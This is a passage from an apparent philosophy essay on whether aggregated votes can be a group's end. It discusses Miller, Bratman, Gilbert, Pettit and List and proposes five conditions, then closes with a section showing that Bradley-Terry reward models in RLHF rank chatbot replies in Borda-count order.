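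Gilbert applies the same idea to belief. She thinks the members of a group can jointly believe something that none of them believes, if they feel bound to speak and act as though it were true when they represent the group. Critics such as K. Brad Wray reply that this is acceptance rather than belief, because people cannot choose their beliefs to suit a goal. This objection has less force against group ends, since people can choose what to aim at.

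### Bratman's institutional intentions

Bratman's two house painters each have to intend that they paint the house, but he does not require this of an institution's members, who may be numerous and may disagree about what they are doing. His account of institutions, from a 2022 book, starts from rules of procedure. In his example of a company that supplies medical goods, a rule might have a sales committee decide which orders to accept. The committee's decision to supply a customer would work as an intention if the warehouse then set the goods aside, the finance department planned for the payment, and the committee turned down other orders that would use the same stock.

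The rules exist because enough people accept them. Bratman describes a core of members who are committed to following the procedures and expect others to do so, surrounded by people who comply for other reasons, such as keeping their jobs or avoiding trouble. The outer group need not care about the procedures, and the core members may care about them without caring about this particular order. Some may think the order is a mistake, and others may never have heard of it. So the company can intend to supply the goods even though many of its core members do not.

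This account does not depend on the discursive dilemma, since a company could have such an intention even if its members' views had never been inconsistent. Strategic voting is therefore less of a threat, because even if the committee's members voted tactically, the result can still guide what the company does next. The account also explains why some outputs are not intentions. The honest banks that produced LIBOR followed an accepted procedure, but they used the resulting figure as information and did nothing to make it come true. The club's summer programme is closer to an intention if the secretary books the venues and the members keep the dates free.

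It is less clear that nobody in the company has the end. Somebody in the warehouse is trying to get the goods to the customer, even if she belongs to the outer group and does it only for her wages. Bratman need not deny this, because on his account the company's intention depends on the role the decision plays, not on whether anyone shares it.

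## Arguments that the members must hold the end

Bratman accepts that a company can have intentions that few of its members share. Miller thinks we can explain votes and similar procedures without such intentions. On his account, every end belongs to the people who take part, and they can hold one of these ends without knowing what the procedure will select.

### The ends of voters

Two friends who toss a coin to settle an argument are using what Miller calls a joint mechanism. The coin toss can also be part of an institution, as when the cricket captains of England and Australia toss a coin to decide who bats first. In every joint mechanism, Miller distinguishes the actions people contribute, the operation that turns those actions into a result, and the result itself.

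The inputs to an election are candidacies as well as votes, because nobody can vote unless somebody stands. These actions depend on one another, since a citizen votes only if others vote too, and nobody would stand without expecting some votes. Under the simplest rule, the operation is that whoever gets the most votes wins, and the output is a result such as "Smith has won".

When two people push a log off a path, their pushing is the joint action, and both are aiming at a clear path. In an election, a further procedure combines the votes, so the result can be one that many voters were not aiming at.

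Smith's supporters do have his victory as a collective end. Each votes for him believing, or at least hoping, that others will do the same. Jones's supporters have a collective end of their own, so Miller sees two joint actions, one of which fails. But he thinks that everyone who votes or stands in good faith also has a procedural end, that the candidate with the most votes should win, whoever that is. Jones's supporters achieve this end when Smith wins.

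Someone can have an end without knowing what would fulfil it. A detective, for example, tries to find out who the murderer is, and would have no need to investigate if they already knew.

An election also needs people to act on its result. Miller describes a convention by which getting the most votes counts as becoming the legitimate office holder, much as saying "I do" at a wedding counts as getting married. People follow the convention by treating the winner as the office holder, for example by obeying the laws he introduces. If enough people refused often enough, the convention would lapse. Miller suggests that something like this led to the 2014 military coup in Thailand. In his paper on political rights, he says that citizens have a joint obligation to accept the results of legitimate political processes.

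### The tenure committee

Miller tests his account on a different tenure committee from Moen's. The university grants tenure only to people who are excellent at research, teaching and service. The votes have the same pattern as those on the pay sacrifice. The three members, A, B and C, each find fault with the candidate in a different area and so oppose tenure, but the candidate gets it if they vote on each area separately.

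Believers in group minds say that if the committee votes on the separate areas, it has reasoned its way to a decision, although none of its members reasoned that way. Miller replies that this involves only two processes, voting and inferring a conclusion from premises. He has already explained voting by the members' ends, and each member does the inferring in her own head. The vote may determine her premises, but she can see for herself what follows from them. A member with the procedural end aims at whatever the vote selects, whether or not anybody likes it, so she can hold that end even if the winner is someone no voter preferred.

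The claim about reasoning is the less important part of this reply. Suppose the members go home after voting and a spreadsheet works out the result. Until they read about it the next day, nobody has inferred that the candidate should get tenure. Pettit would presumably say that the committee has still decided, because he bases his view on what the decision will lead the committee to do, not on where the inference took place. But Miller can still say that the members wanted whatever result the spreadsheet returned.

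Miller says that both procedures also have a further collective end, which is to determine whether a candidate is worthy of tenure. A, B and C each believe that this candidate is not. They might treat the votes on the separate areas as evidence, since two colleagues who disagree with A about the candidate's teaching may well be right. If that evidence changes their minds, they will no longer all reject the committee's conclusion. If it doesn't, they will think that the committee got the answer wrong and that the vote achieved only its procedural end. Miller therefore has to rely on the procedural end alone in this second case, which is the hardest one for individualists.

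### Responsibility for a bad result

David Copp and Pettit have used such cases to argue that groups can be to blame when their members are not. Suppose the university's only procedure is flawed and leads the committee to treat the candidate unjustly. This wrongs the candidate, so somebody must be responsible. It seems that we cannot blame the members, because they just followed the only procedure they had, so only the committee itself is left to blame.

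Miller answers that the members could have refused to take part, unless someone coerced them. Refusing might have been worse, because most candidates who come before the committee get a just result. If so, the members did the right thing overall and do not deserve blame. They are still jointly responsible for wronging the candidate, because they accepted the procedure and used it. Not knowing how it would turn out does not excuse them, since people who use a joint mechanism should realise that its results are often unpredictable and may be bad.

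Plausibly, someone can be responsible in this way without being blameworthy. A doctor who misses a friend's wedding to treat an injured stranger has done nothing blameworthy, but she still owes the friend an explanation. The philosopher András Szigeti also defended individualism in a 2014 essay, against the charge that it leaves some wrongs with nobody to answer for them. Miller refers to him when discussing a version of the case in which the committee gives this candidate tenure and unfairly denies it to others.

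However, people can be responsible for something they were not aiming at, as the factory's owners are for the smoke that drifts over the town. So Miller's answer does not show that any member of the committee had the unjust result as an end. Likewise, even if Copp and Pettit could show that the committee was to blame, that would not show that it was aiming at that result.

### Wollheim's paradox

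A woman who voted for Jones may accept that Smith has won. She wanted the winner to take office, but it doesn't follow that she wanted Smith to take office, just as a detective who wants to catch the murderer need not want to catch her own brother, even if he did it. Once she knows the result, though, she can achieve her procedural end only if Smith takes office. If she is an election official and stays up all night to certify his victory, she is aiming at his taking office as a means of having the winner take office. She would merely be tolerating his taking office if she went home and complained.

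The philosopher Richard Wollheim published a puzzle in 1962 about voters who believe in democracy. A citizen believes that policy A ought to be enacted, and votes for it. As a democrat, she also believes that whichever policy the majority chooses ought to be enacted. The majority chooses policy B, which is incompatible with A. She now seems to believe both that A ought to be enacted and that B ought to be. According to *A Resolution of Wollheim's Paradox* (1993), Wollheim asked how she can accept the choice of the democratic "machine" when she has already declared that A is the right policy.

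One might say that a voter who favours A only wants it on condition that most people agree with her. González-Ricoy, in *Democratic Legitimacy and the Paradox of Persisting Opposition*, explains why this can't be true of everyone. He imagines Mary, who distrusts her own judgement in restaurants, so when she and her friends choose a dish to share, she votes for whatever she thinks the majority will choose. This works as long as enough of the others know what they want. If they were all like Mary, each vote would depend on the others, and nothing would determine what they ordered. So a group whose members had only the procedural end of following the majority would have nothing to aggregate.

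Some citizens go along with B only because resisting it would be too burdensome, but González-Ricoy thinks that others would not impose A on their fellow citizens even if they had the power.

His own solution is that her two judgements rest on different kinds of principle. She thinks that A ought to be enacted because it is just, and that B ought to be enacted because a legitimate procedure selected it. The first judgement is about what ought to be done, and the second is about what ought to be done if people are to follow a common authority. *Wollheim's paradox of democracy* (1967) had already suggested that the voter is answering two different questions. González-Ricoy adds reasons why a person who is certain she is right might still defer to the majority. For instance, her opponents' views may be reasonable even if they are mistaken, and imposing a policy on people for their own good would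 be paternalistic.

This solution seems to remove the contradiction between the citizen's beliefs, but it does not explain what she is aiming at. Suppose she works for the ministry that has to carry out B. She can believe both that A is the right policy and that B ought to go ahead, but she cannot both carry out B and obstruct it. If she has the procedural end, she will carry out B, perhaps while campaigning for its repeal in her own time. If she sincerely believes that B ought to go ahead but deliberately loses the paperwork, she does not have that end.

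The solution also works for procedures that do not aggregate anything. González-Ricoy notes that the same puzzle could arise for someone who believes that the Pope's choice, or the result of a lottery, ought to be enacted. People can have the procedural end that a lottery's result should stand, although the result reflects nobody's opinion. So even if a procedural end can explain why people carry out the result of a vote, it gives no reason to think that the result expresses what they wanted.

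### Accepting a result and aiming at it

People sometimes work hard for a result they dislike. In July 2013 the Egyptian army removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi. González-Ricoy suggests that some of those who protested against the coup may have opposed Morsi's policies. He quotes a Cairo demonstrator who said the protests "have nothing to do with Morsi, the Muslim Brotherhood, or Islam" and were about the polls and democracy. If some protesters did dislike Morsi's policies, they did more than accept the election result. They tried to restore it after the army overturned it, as one would expect if the result was their end.

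Most people who accept election results never have to do anything like this. In a review that González-Ricoy cites, the psychologist Tom Tyler concluded that people decide how far to defer to authorities mainly by judging whether their procedures are fair. This is some evidence for Miller's view that people care about procedures as well as results. But people can defer to a decision while merely putting up with it. A citizen can also fulfil an obligation to accept Smith's victory without doing anything to help him take office. So the procedural end makes a result a person's own end only if that person is prepared to do something to bring it about.

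It is also unclear how far people's procedural ends extend. When the three colleagues at the airport discover that none of them thinks they should take the train, they will probably look for a taxi. If so, they never had the end of carrying out whatever the vote selected. At most, they wanted the vote to settle the matter if they disagreed. The members of a large electorate cannot so easily find out what the others think, and they may carry out a result that they would all have abandoned if they had known.

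Suppose, however, that the colleagues do board the train. Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, uses this case to raise a problem for Pettit. Each colleague is acting against her own judgement about what they should do, which looks irrational. But Pettit argues that people in such a group have good practical reasons to keep its decisions consistent, which is hard to reconcile with their being irrational when they do so. Their behaviour would make sense if each intended to act on the group's decision. But then the group's intention would be closer to theirs, and we would have less need of a group mind to explain why they boarded.

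Roth grants that Pettit could avoid this problem by treating group minds as part of a scientific explanation. A social scientist can accept that the members of a rational group are irrational as individuals. But the explanation would have to be good enough to overcome people's doubts about group minds, and Roth finds that Pettit does little to defend such an explanation.

Someone could object that Roth's explanation mentions the group's decision, and that a decision is itself an attitude of the group. Miller's version avoids this difficulty. Each colleague can aim to do whatever follows from the majority votes on safety, speed and scenery, and we can describe this aim by mentioning only three people's votes and a rule.

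### People who take part only for pay

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman and the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro have both objected that people who work only for pay may not share their organisation's ends. For example, a clerk who counts ballots for an hourly wage may not care whether the winner takes office.

Miller can answer that the clerk holds the end implicitly, but this is believable only if she is more like the librarian who rearranges the shelves than like the indifferent guard.

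Miller can also say that the clerk's end is more local. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his theory treats an organisation's work as layers of joint actions. In a battle, the members of a mortar squad jointly fire on the enemy's guns, pilots jointly provide air cover, and foot soldiers jointly advance to take the ground. Each joint action has its own collective end, and together they serve to defeat the enemy. The clerk and her colleagues might similarly have the collective end of counting the ballots at their table correctly. If she does not care even about that, Miller can say that she is only assisting the others, since he accepts that people can help with an end they do not share.

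People who work only for pay may still share the end. A bricklayer with no interest in architecture will try to build a wall that stands up if his pay depends on it. The wall is a means to his wages, but he is still aiming at it. The objection that paid workers do not share the end is strongest when they get the same wages whether or not the work achieves its purpose.

If Miller says that some people in an institution have only local ends or are merely assisting, he has to give up the idea that everyone in it shares its ends. Suppose each soldier aims only to reach the next ridge, and only the general aims to win the battle. By Miller's definition, victory is then the general's own end, which the soldiers help him achieve, and not a collective end of the army. But the general still holds that end, much as a project manager might in a company.

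The same doubt can arise about a vote. If people voted only to avoid a fine, and officials counted the votes only for their wages, the winner might be the same as in a country of enthusiastic democrats, but it would be hard to find anyone with the procedural end. Miller can reply that these people are not taking part in good faith. But if "good faith" just means having the procedural end, it is trivially true that everyone who votes in good faith has it. He needs an independent test of good faith, such as whether voters would object to a miscount that favoured their own candidate.

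### Benchmarks and databases

Miller says that although none of the banks that set LIBOR is aiming at 3 per cent, each has the end that the mechanism should produce the average rate, whatever it is. The banks also want the rate to serve as a benchmark, and so do the people who use it in their contracts but submit no estimates. A bank that skews its estimate, by contrast, supplies an input while working against the purpose of the arrangement.

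An election depends on a convention in a way that a benchmark does not. Miller imagines a newcomer to the market whose colleagues tell him, as a joke, that hardly anyone else uses the benchmark. He will still use it if he thinks it is accurate, whereas Smith cannot govern if everyone ignores his victory. So the honest banks have achieved their procedural end once the average is published, and they do not have to make the 3 per cent figure true. People can therefore fully share a procedural end without ever aiming at the output.

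Miller's third example, after voting and benchmarks, is a police database. The internal affairs department of a large force keeps records of officers' careers, finances and known associates, and of complaints against them. A team draws up a profile of a corrupt officer, which might include at least five years' experience, many complaints, a job in narcotics, money problems and criminal friends. Officer O'Rourke searches the database for people who fit the profile and finds Officer O'Malley.

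Miller says that O'Rourke and the team had the collective end of identifying whoever fitted the profile, though none of them had heard of O'Malley. They are like voters who want whoever gets the most votes to win. But the search also depended on facts about O'Malley, some of which may have come from his bank, and O'Malley certainly did not share the team's end. Miller puts "participants" in inverted commas here because corrupt officers are the opponents of the people running the search.

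The example shows that a result can depend on what someone has done even if he has no end that concerns the result. O'Malley did not run up debts to help the department. Voters are different because they know that they are contributing to a result and usually mean to. A customer who fills in a satisfaction survey to get a discount is somewhere in between. She gives her opinion knowingly, and the shop adds it to an average, but she may not care what the average is or whether anyone calculates it. We cannot tell from her answers whether she has the procedural end.

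### What remains in dispute

Kirk Ludwig defends individualism by analysing how we talk about groups. The sentence "Germany intends to invade Poland" seems to imply that a country has a mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ludwig explains such sentences in terms of the intentions of individual members. He also points out that "the Supreme Court of the US" is a description, like "the President of the US", so it could have referred to different people. The court's actions at any time are the actions of its justices at that time.

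If Ludwig is right, we cannot infer that groups have minds from true statements that they intend things. But he still needs to find individuals with suitable intentions, which is difficult if we want to say the company intends the pay sacrifice, since every employee is against it. He thinks people intend something together when they have interlocking intentions to achieve it through a shared plan. The employees might have such intentions if their plan was to do whatever followed from the votes on the premises. So he seems to need the procedural end as much as Miller does.

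Pettit could accept that the employees have this end, since he agrees that a group can act only through its members and that they have to go along with its procedures. Miller agrees that a procedure can select something that no member prefers. They might also agree about what the employees will do next. Pettit says that the company intends the sacrifice as soon as the votes on the premises are in. Miller can say that the employees then aim only at whatever the votes imply, and that some of them will aim at the sacrifice once they start to carry it out. It is hard to think of an observation that would show which description is correct.

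Miller argues, by Occam's razor, that if we can explain voting and similar mechanisms by the ends of individuals, we should not posit group minds as well. He adds that these mechanisms are supposed to be among the hardest cases for individualists, so his success with them is evidence for individualism about other social institutions.

The argument from simplicity is persuasive for a committee whose members all want its procedure to settle the matter. But the objection about pay suggests that a large organisation is a harder case than voting, because it may carry out a decision through people who neither want the result nor care whether anyone follows the procedure. On Bratman's account, the organisation can still intend the result. If Miller can find nobody aiming at it, he has to say that it is only a by-product of many people doing their jobs. That would be hard to believe if those people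 kept finding new ways to bring about the result whenever something went wrong.

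## Conditions under which an aggregated output is the group's end

### A poll and a referendum

In March a polling firm asks every adult in a small town whether the town should build a swimming pool, and 60 per cent say yes. In April the town holds a binding referendum on the same question. Everyone answers as they did in March, and the clerks count the answers the same way. It would be odd to say after the poll that the town was trying to build a pool, but after the referendum this could well be true. If nothing then happened, a resident could complain that the town was failing to do what it had decided.

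The rule had the same inputs and returned the same output both times, so the counting cannot explain the difference.

Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, gives a similar pair of cases in which the majorities also conflict. A television station asks three viewers whether Olympic diving should replace either *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men* one evening. Two want the diving to replace one of the programmes, but two want to keep *Game of Thrones* and two want to keep *Mad Men*. Votes that conflicted in this way would be a problem for a panel of judges. Here they may be a problem for the station, but they are not one for the viewers. Townsend explains that the difference depends on whose purpose the answers serve. If the three viewers bought the station together, the same answers would become their problem.

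### Five conditions

The accounts of group ends in the last two sections each explain part of what the poll lacks. Together they suggest five conditions for an aggregated output to be the group's end.

- **Membership.** There is a definite group, and its members gave the answers that the rule combined. This comes from Miller's account of joint mechanisms, in which people knowingly contribute actions to a result.
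- **Acceptance.** The members, or a committed core of them, accept that the output settles what they will pursue. Miller's procedural end is one form of acceptance. Gilbert's joint commitment and the commitment of Bratman's core members are others.
- **A question about aims.** The members are answering a question about what to do or bring about, and not only about what they like or what is true. Sen's distinction between interests and judgements points this way, as does Miller's treatment of LIBOR.
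- **Consistency.** The group's outputs fit together well enough to act on, across different issues and over time, and the group has some way of repairing conflicts. Pettit and List supply this condition.
- **Uptake.** The output guides what people in the group do until the group revises it. This is the main idea in Bratman's account of institutional intentions.

The list combines parts of rival theories, and none of these philosophers would accept all of it. But we can test whether each condition makes a difference by looking for a case that lacks it and meets as many of the others as possible.

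### Removing one condition at a time

Every winter a farmers' cooperative plants whichever crop fetched the highest price that year, and this year it was barley. The price reflects the choices of thousands of brewers, feed merchants and growers. The cooperative's members have agreed to be guided by it, so growing barley may well be an end of the cooperative. But it is not a collective end of the buyers and sellers who set the price, because they do not form a group and were not telling anyone what to plant.

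If two friends toss a coin to choose between the coast and the mountains, and then pack for the coast, a week at the coast is their end. It isn't their aggregated choice, because neither friend's opinion went into it. Membership therefore differs from the other conditions. A group can have an end without having supplied the inputs, but we can't credit that end to the views of whoever supplied them.

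Acceptance is missing if the councillors see the March poll and decide to build the pool because it is popular. The residents are a definite group, they answered a question about what the town should do, and the result is guiding action. But building the pool is an end of the council, which treated the poll as advice. If the councillors had announced beforehand that they would do whatever the poll favoured, and the residents had answered on that understanding, the poll would in effect have been a referendum.

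Acceptance does not have to be enthusiastic, or even free. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit allows that members may go along with a group only because the alternative is starvation, and on Bratman's account only the core has to be committed to the rules. This makes it hard to say how small the core can be. If three colonels run a country and everyone else obeys out of fear, we might prefer to say that the colonels have ends and the means to impose them. Pettit similarly concedes that we could regard a group that simply follows one spokesperson as a single agent with helpers.

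A jury can meet every condition except the one about aims. Its members accept that their vote settles the verdict, and the judge acts on it. But if they find that the defendant set fire to the barn, his having done so is not an end of the jury, because they were trying to find out whether he did. Questions about taste are similar. The members of a wine club may all like an expensive burgundy best and still think the club should order something cheaper, so the club's buyer cannot learn what they want her to do from a vote on their favourite wine.

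The employees who vote on the pay sacrifice are answering questions about danger, effectiveness and cost. Two of these are largely questions of fact. The employees' answers bear on what to do only because they have already agreed that three yeses mean giving up the pay rise. So a group can set itself an end by voting on facts, provided its members have accepted a rule linking the answers to an action.

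Uptake is missing when nobody enforces a law even though people break it. Suppose a parliament bans feeding pigeons in public squares, but the police ignore the ban, nobody appoints wardens, and members of parliament keep feeding the birds. The vote was valid and the members accept it, but it would be strange to say that parliament is trying to stop people from feeding pigeons. By contrast, if a harbour has a law against piracy but no pirate has visited for a century, the coastguard would still act if one turned up. The end may therefore only be latent, like that of the sleeping lifeboat crew.

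*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* uses a related test when it looks at which parts of a Supreme Court decision later judges rely on. But many of those judges sit on other courts, and how outsiders use a group's output is weaker evidence of the group's ends than how its own members and officials use it.

### A club that overspends

Suppose the lecture, the boat trip and the dinner cost £400 each and the club has £1,000. Ana, Ben and Chloe each vote for a different pair of events, which would cost £800, so each event gets a majority. They also vote unanimously not to spend more than the club has. Each member's votes are consistent, but the club has decided to hold three events for £1,200 and to spend no more than £1,000.

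The club may still have an end despite this. Bratman's video game player can try for two targets although he cannot hit both, and the secretary might start planning all three events in the hope that a supplier will lower its price. But if none does and the club has no way of choosing, she may pay whichever bills arrive first. It would then be hard to say that the club was aiming at the two events that happened to go ahead.

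Pettit describes how a group could repair such a conflict. The group checks each new vote against the earlier ones, and if they conflict, it finds the smallest inconsistent set of votes and withdraws at least one of them. Here the set contains the votes for the three events and the vote on spending. If the club had also voted to leave the clubhouse unlocked on Sundays, that decision could stand. The club could ask a committee to do the checking, or to draw up a list of affordable programmes for the members to choose from. If nobody was willing to give way, Pettit says, the group would have failed and might have to dissolve.

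Townsend finds it puzzling how a group could start keeping its judgements consistent. Pettit believes that a collection of people becomes an agent by taking steps to do this, but only an agent seems able to take such steps. Townsend grants that people with a shared purpose each have a reason to avoid conflicting decisions, since these would defeat the purpose, but he doubts that they can act on that reason together unless they are already a group agent.

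The acceptance condition concerns what members accept because a group that had to accept its own procedure would need attitudes before it could acquire any. The club example suggests how to avoid this problem. Ana, Ben and Chloe can each agree to a rule of checking new votes against old ones, even if the club has no attitudes yet.

### Agreement on what an issue is about

A group will have fewer conflicts to repair if its members see an issue in the same way. Suppose a city is deciding whether to end passenger flights at its airport, keep them as they are, or expand them. We can put these options in a line, with keeping the flights in the middle. A person's ranking is single-peaked on this line if she likes options less the further they are from her favourite in either direction. Someone who most wants to end the flights would then rather keep them than expand them. Of the six possible rankings,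 only the two that put keeping the flights last are not single-peaked.

If everybody's ranking fits the same line and the number of voters is odd, majority voting cannot produce a cycle. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when voters are ordered by their favourites, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option. The middle voter prefers her favourite to any option on its left, and so does everyone whose favourite is at the same point or further right. Together they are a majority, and the same argument works for options on the right.

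Without such a line, a cycle can occur, as it does in the trustees' choice among projects A, B and C. Whichever project we put in the middle, one trustee ranks it last, so the three rankings cannot all be single-peaked.

Black's result also means that at least one member supports the output. The winner is the middle voter's favourite, so it can't be an option that nobody ranks first, as project M was. If the members of a group see an issue in this way, they are less likely to end up with an aim that none of them would have chosen.

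People's rankings can fit one line even when they disagree about the answer and agree only about what the choice involves. List calls this "meta-agreement". For example, people discussing power stations may come to see the issue as a trade-off between cost and cleanliness. They then learn that coal is cheap and dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. Someone who cares most about the environment will rank wind first, gas second and coal third, and someone who cares most about cost will do the reverse.

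*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested whether discussion has this effect, using nine Deliberative Polls from the United States, Australia and Britain that covered thirteen issues. In a Deliberative Poll, the organisers interview a random sample and send them balanced briefing materials. The participants then spend a weekend discussing the issues in small groups and questioning experts and policymakers, and then answer the same questions again.

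For each issue, the researchers found the line that fitted the most people's rankings and calculated what share of people that was. They expected discussion to make less difference on issues the public had already talked about a great deal.

| Earlier public attention | Issues | Average share before | Average share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: Texas electricity policies, sharing property taxes around New Haven | 7 | 49% | 63% |
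| Moderate: goals for Texas electricity | 3 | 31% | 42% |
| High: New Haven airport, Australian head of state, British monarchy | 3 | 75% | 74% |

Rankings fit a line more easily when there are fewer options. With three options and no ties, at least two-thirds of people's rankings will always fit some line, but with five the minimum is two-fifteenths. This helps explain why the last group starts so high. The increases still follow the same pattern after a rough correction for the number of options. Across all thirteen issues, the average increase was 10 percentage points.

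The participants did not generally move towards the same answer. A measure of agreement on first choices rose for only four of the thirteen issues. Before the weekend, the most popular first choice on sharing property taxes was for the state to offer towns incentives, with 40 per cent. Afterwards it was voluntary agreements between towns, with 39 per cent. Yet the share of people whose rankings fitted a line from full local control to compulsory sharing rose from 52 to 80 per cent.

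People might have been copying the rankings of politicians they liked. But on the ten issues for which List and colleagues could measure knowledge, the share rose by 15 points among participants who knew more at the end and by only 5 among the rest. This suggests that learning played a part, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. An experiment in New Haven gives better evidence that discussion was the cause. Half of the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed taxes first. In both halves, most or all of the change on taxes came in the period when they discussed taxes.

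These results support the idea that discussion can make a group's choices more coherent, at least on issues that people haven't argued about much before. They don't show that the participants acquired any ends as a group, because a Deliberative Poll measures individual opinions. In the Australian poll, the share of participants whose first choice was a republic with a president appointed by parliament rose from 21 to 64 per cent. The electorate rejected that proposal in the 1999 referendum, but nobody concluded that the participants had failed to achieve a collective end.

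Single-peaked rankings also prevent cycles only within one set of options. They would not have prevented the club's votes on three separate events from conflicting with its vote on spending, so a group that makes many decisions still needs a way to resolve conflicts between them.

### An output that every member rejects

The pay sacrifice could meet all five conditions. The employees cast the votes, agreed that the three majorities would settle the matter, and knew that three yeses would mean giving up the rise. They could treat the result as overriding their own views on the sacrifice, and the manager could order the safety equipment. Yet every employee would still think the sacrifice was a mistake. Those who doubt that the sacrifice is the employees' end may feel that the employees should have the chance to say yes or no to the result itself.

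Ratification is a later act by which members accept, as a whole, an output that a procedure has produced. A committee might draft a constitution clause by clause and then put the finished text to a public vote. If we required ratification, most outputs that everyone rejects would never become ends, because the members would vote them down. Members would aim at any that survived, if only as a means to something else. The employees might confirm the sacrifice because they feared that nobody would trust the company's procedure again if they ignored it, but then they would be aiming at the sacrifice in order to protect the procedure. So requiring ratification comes very close to assuming that a group cannot have an end that its members lack.

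Accepting the procedure beforehand gives the employees only the procedural end. A public vote to ratify the sacrifice would be a good way to make it their collective end, since each would then know that the others were aiming at it. But Miller does not need to require a vote, because they could also just start making the sacrifice together. They might also decide not to make it. In its discussion of the tenure committee, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people whose procedure gives a result they all disagree with perhaps ought to abandon the procedure.

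On Gilbert's view, prior acceptance could be enough, since the employees' private objections would not cancel a joint commitment to follow the votes. But the employees can cancel it together, and since they all oppose the sacrifice, they may only have to tell each other so. An end of this kind would depend on members keeping their objections to themselves, which is more likely in a large organisation than in a company of three.

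Bratman would look at what happens next. If the core members are committed enough to the rules that the result shapes the company's budget and later decisions, then the company intends the sacrifice, whether or not anyone has ratified it. If they quietly obstruct the result, it is not working as an intention, and a vote to ratify it would change this only if it also changed what they did.

Pettit and List do not require ratification either, but they think a group can revise a premise instead of accepting whatever follows from its first votes. Pettit says legal scholars neglected this option because it seemed irrelevant to courts. For him, a group reasons as a group whether it accepts the conclusion or revises a premise, since either way it keeps its judgements consistent, even though this means departing from what most of its members think about something.

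Which judgement the group revises makes a large difference to whose ends it pursues. Suppose the employees keep their pay rise and revise the judgement that the safety measure would work. The company then officially believes something that two of its three members deny, but it aims at what all of them want. If they give up the rise instead, the company agrees with most of them about each premise but with none of them about what to do. Revising a premise also departs from fewer of their individual judgements, four out of twelve rather than six. So a group can have a mind of its own in Pettit's sense while its ends remain those of its members and only its beliefs differ from theirs.

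The employees may still have good reasons to accept the conclusion. They may be better at judging the danger and the equipment than at weighing everything together, especially when their own pay is at stake. They may also have made a promise. Pettit says a group can pledge to act in a certain way, which rules out the excuse that it later changed its mind. If the company had told a safety inspector that it would be bound by the three votes, the employees could not so easily decide later that the equipment was useless.

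Ratification may not be needed to answer the worry about outputs that everyone rejects. It may be enough that the members know the result, know what the others think of it, and have a real chance to reverse it. If the employees know that they all oppose the sacrifice, could call it off at the next meeting, and carry on anyway, it is reasonable to call the sacrifice one of their company's ends. Their silence would mean much less if each believed that the other two were in favour.

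### How each account would change the list

The accounts of Miller, Gilbert, Bratman, and Pettit and List suggest roughly how each would treat these five conditions, though none discusses them as a set.

| | Miller | Gilbert | Bratman | Pettit and List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Those who take part in good faith | Those who are jointly committed | A core and others who comply | Those who knowingly go along |
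| Acceptance | Each has the procedural end | Nobody can cancel the commitment alone | The core is committed to the rules | Members go along, willingly or not |
| Question about aims | Yes, or the output is only information | Yes for ends, but groups can also have beliefs | The output has to work as an intention | The group needs both aims and beliefs |
| Consistency | Only for each member | Not essential | Plans must fit together | Essential |
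| Uptake | Members aim at the output as a means | They are bound to act, even if they don't | Essential | The group is disposed to act |
| Ratification | One way for the output to become an end | Not needed, but members can cancel together | Not needed | Not needed, but the group may revise a premise |

Miller would mainly amend the first two conditions. He would not allow a core to accept the output for everyone else, and would say that anyone outside the core is only helping. Bratman would relax the requirement that members supply the inputs, because in his example a sales committee can settle what the whole company intends. Flanagan, who thinks that a group's intentions can clash with its own reasons, would drop the consistency condition.

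Pettit would probably object that the list looks at one output at a time. The strangers who formed a human chain to save a child could have met most of the conditions by voting to do so first, but Pettit would still not count them as a group agent, because he requires procedures that cover other situations. That requirement seems fair for being an agent but too strong for having an end, because the people in the chain were trying to save the child even if they never did anything together again.

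Townsend tentatively suggests that whether a group is a person may also depend on how others treat it. Outsiders matter when a group makes promises, since somebody has to be able to hold the group to them. But four people planning to steal a painting can have an end that nobody else knows about.

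## Training AI on pooled annotator preferences

Suppose Dina, Eli and Faye are also annotators. A company shows them four possible chatbot replies to a question, A, M, B and C, two at a time, and asks which they prefer. They rank the replies just as they ranked the charity's projects, so M is everyone's second choice. The company fits a reward model to their answers and trains the chatbot to give replies that score highly. Whether the resulting objective is an end of the three annotators depends partly on how the reward model combines their answers and partly on what they thought they were doing when they answered.

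### How comparisons become rewards

Developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives each reply i a number rᵢ, its reward, and predicts that someone who compares i with j will choose i with probability

P(i over j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

If two replies have the same reward, each has a predicted probability of 50 per cent of being preferred. If one reply's reward is higher by 1, its probability rises to 73 per cent, and if it is higher by 3, to 95 per cent. Only the differences between rewards affect the prediction, so we can set any one reward to zero.

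The developers look for the rewards that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. Let pᵢⱼ be the share of annotators who prefer i to j, and suppose that all pairs are compared equally often. Raising rᵢ a little improves the fit with the comparisons that i wins and worsens the fit with those it loses. At the best fit, these effects cancel for every reply, which happens when

Σⱼ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ

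Both sums run over all the other replies. If reply i is compared once with each of them, the left side is the number of wins the model predicts for i, and the right side is the number i actually gets on average.

The right side is also i's Borda count divided by the number of annotators. Of any two replies, the one with the higher reward always has the larger total on the left, because it has a better predicted chance against each of the remaining replies and a better than even chance against the other one in the pair. So the rewards rank the replies in the same order as the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved this for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

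The result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each reply any score. If the developers sample some replies more often than others, comparisons against those replies count for more.

### Two examples

M wins two-thirds of its comparisons with each of the other replies. Among A, B and C, each reply wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one of the other two and one-third with the other. If we set A's reward to zero, the best fit gives B and C rewards of zero and M a reward of ln 2, or about 0.69. Since σ(ln 2) is two-thirds, the model predicts 3 × 2/3 = 2 wins for M and 1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 4/3 wins for each of the others, which match the actual totals.

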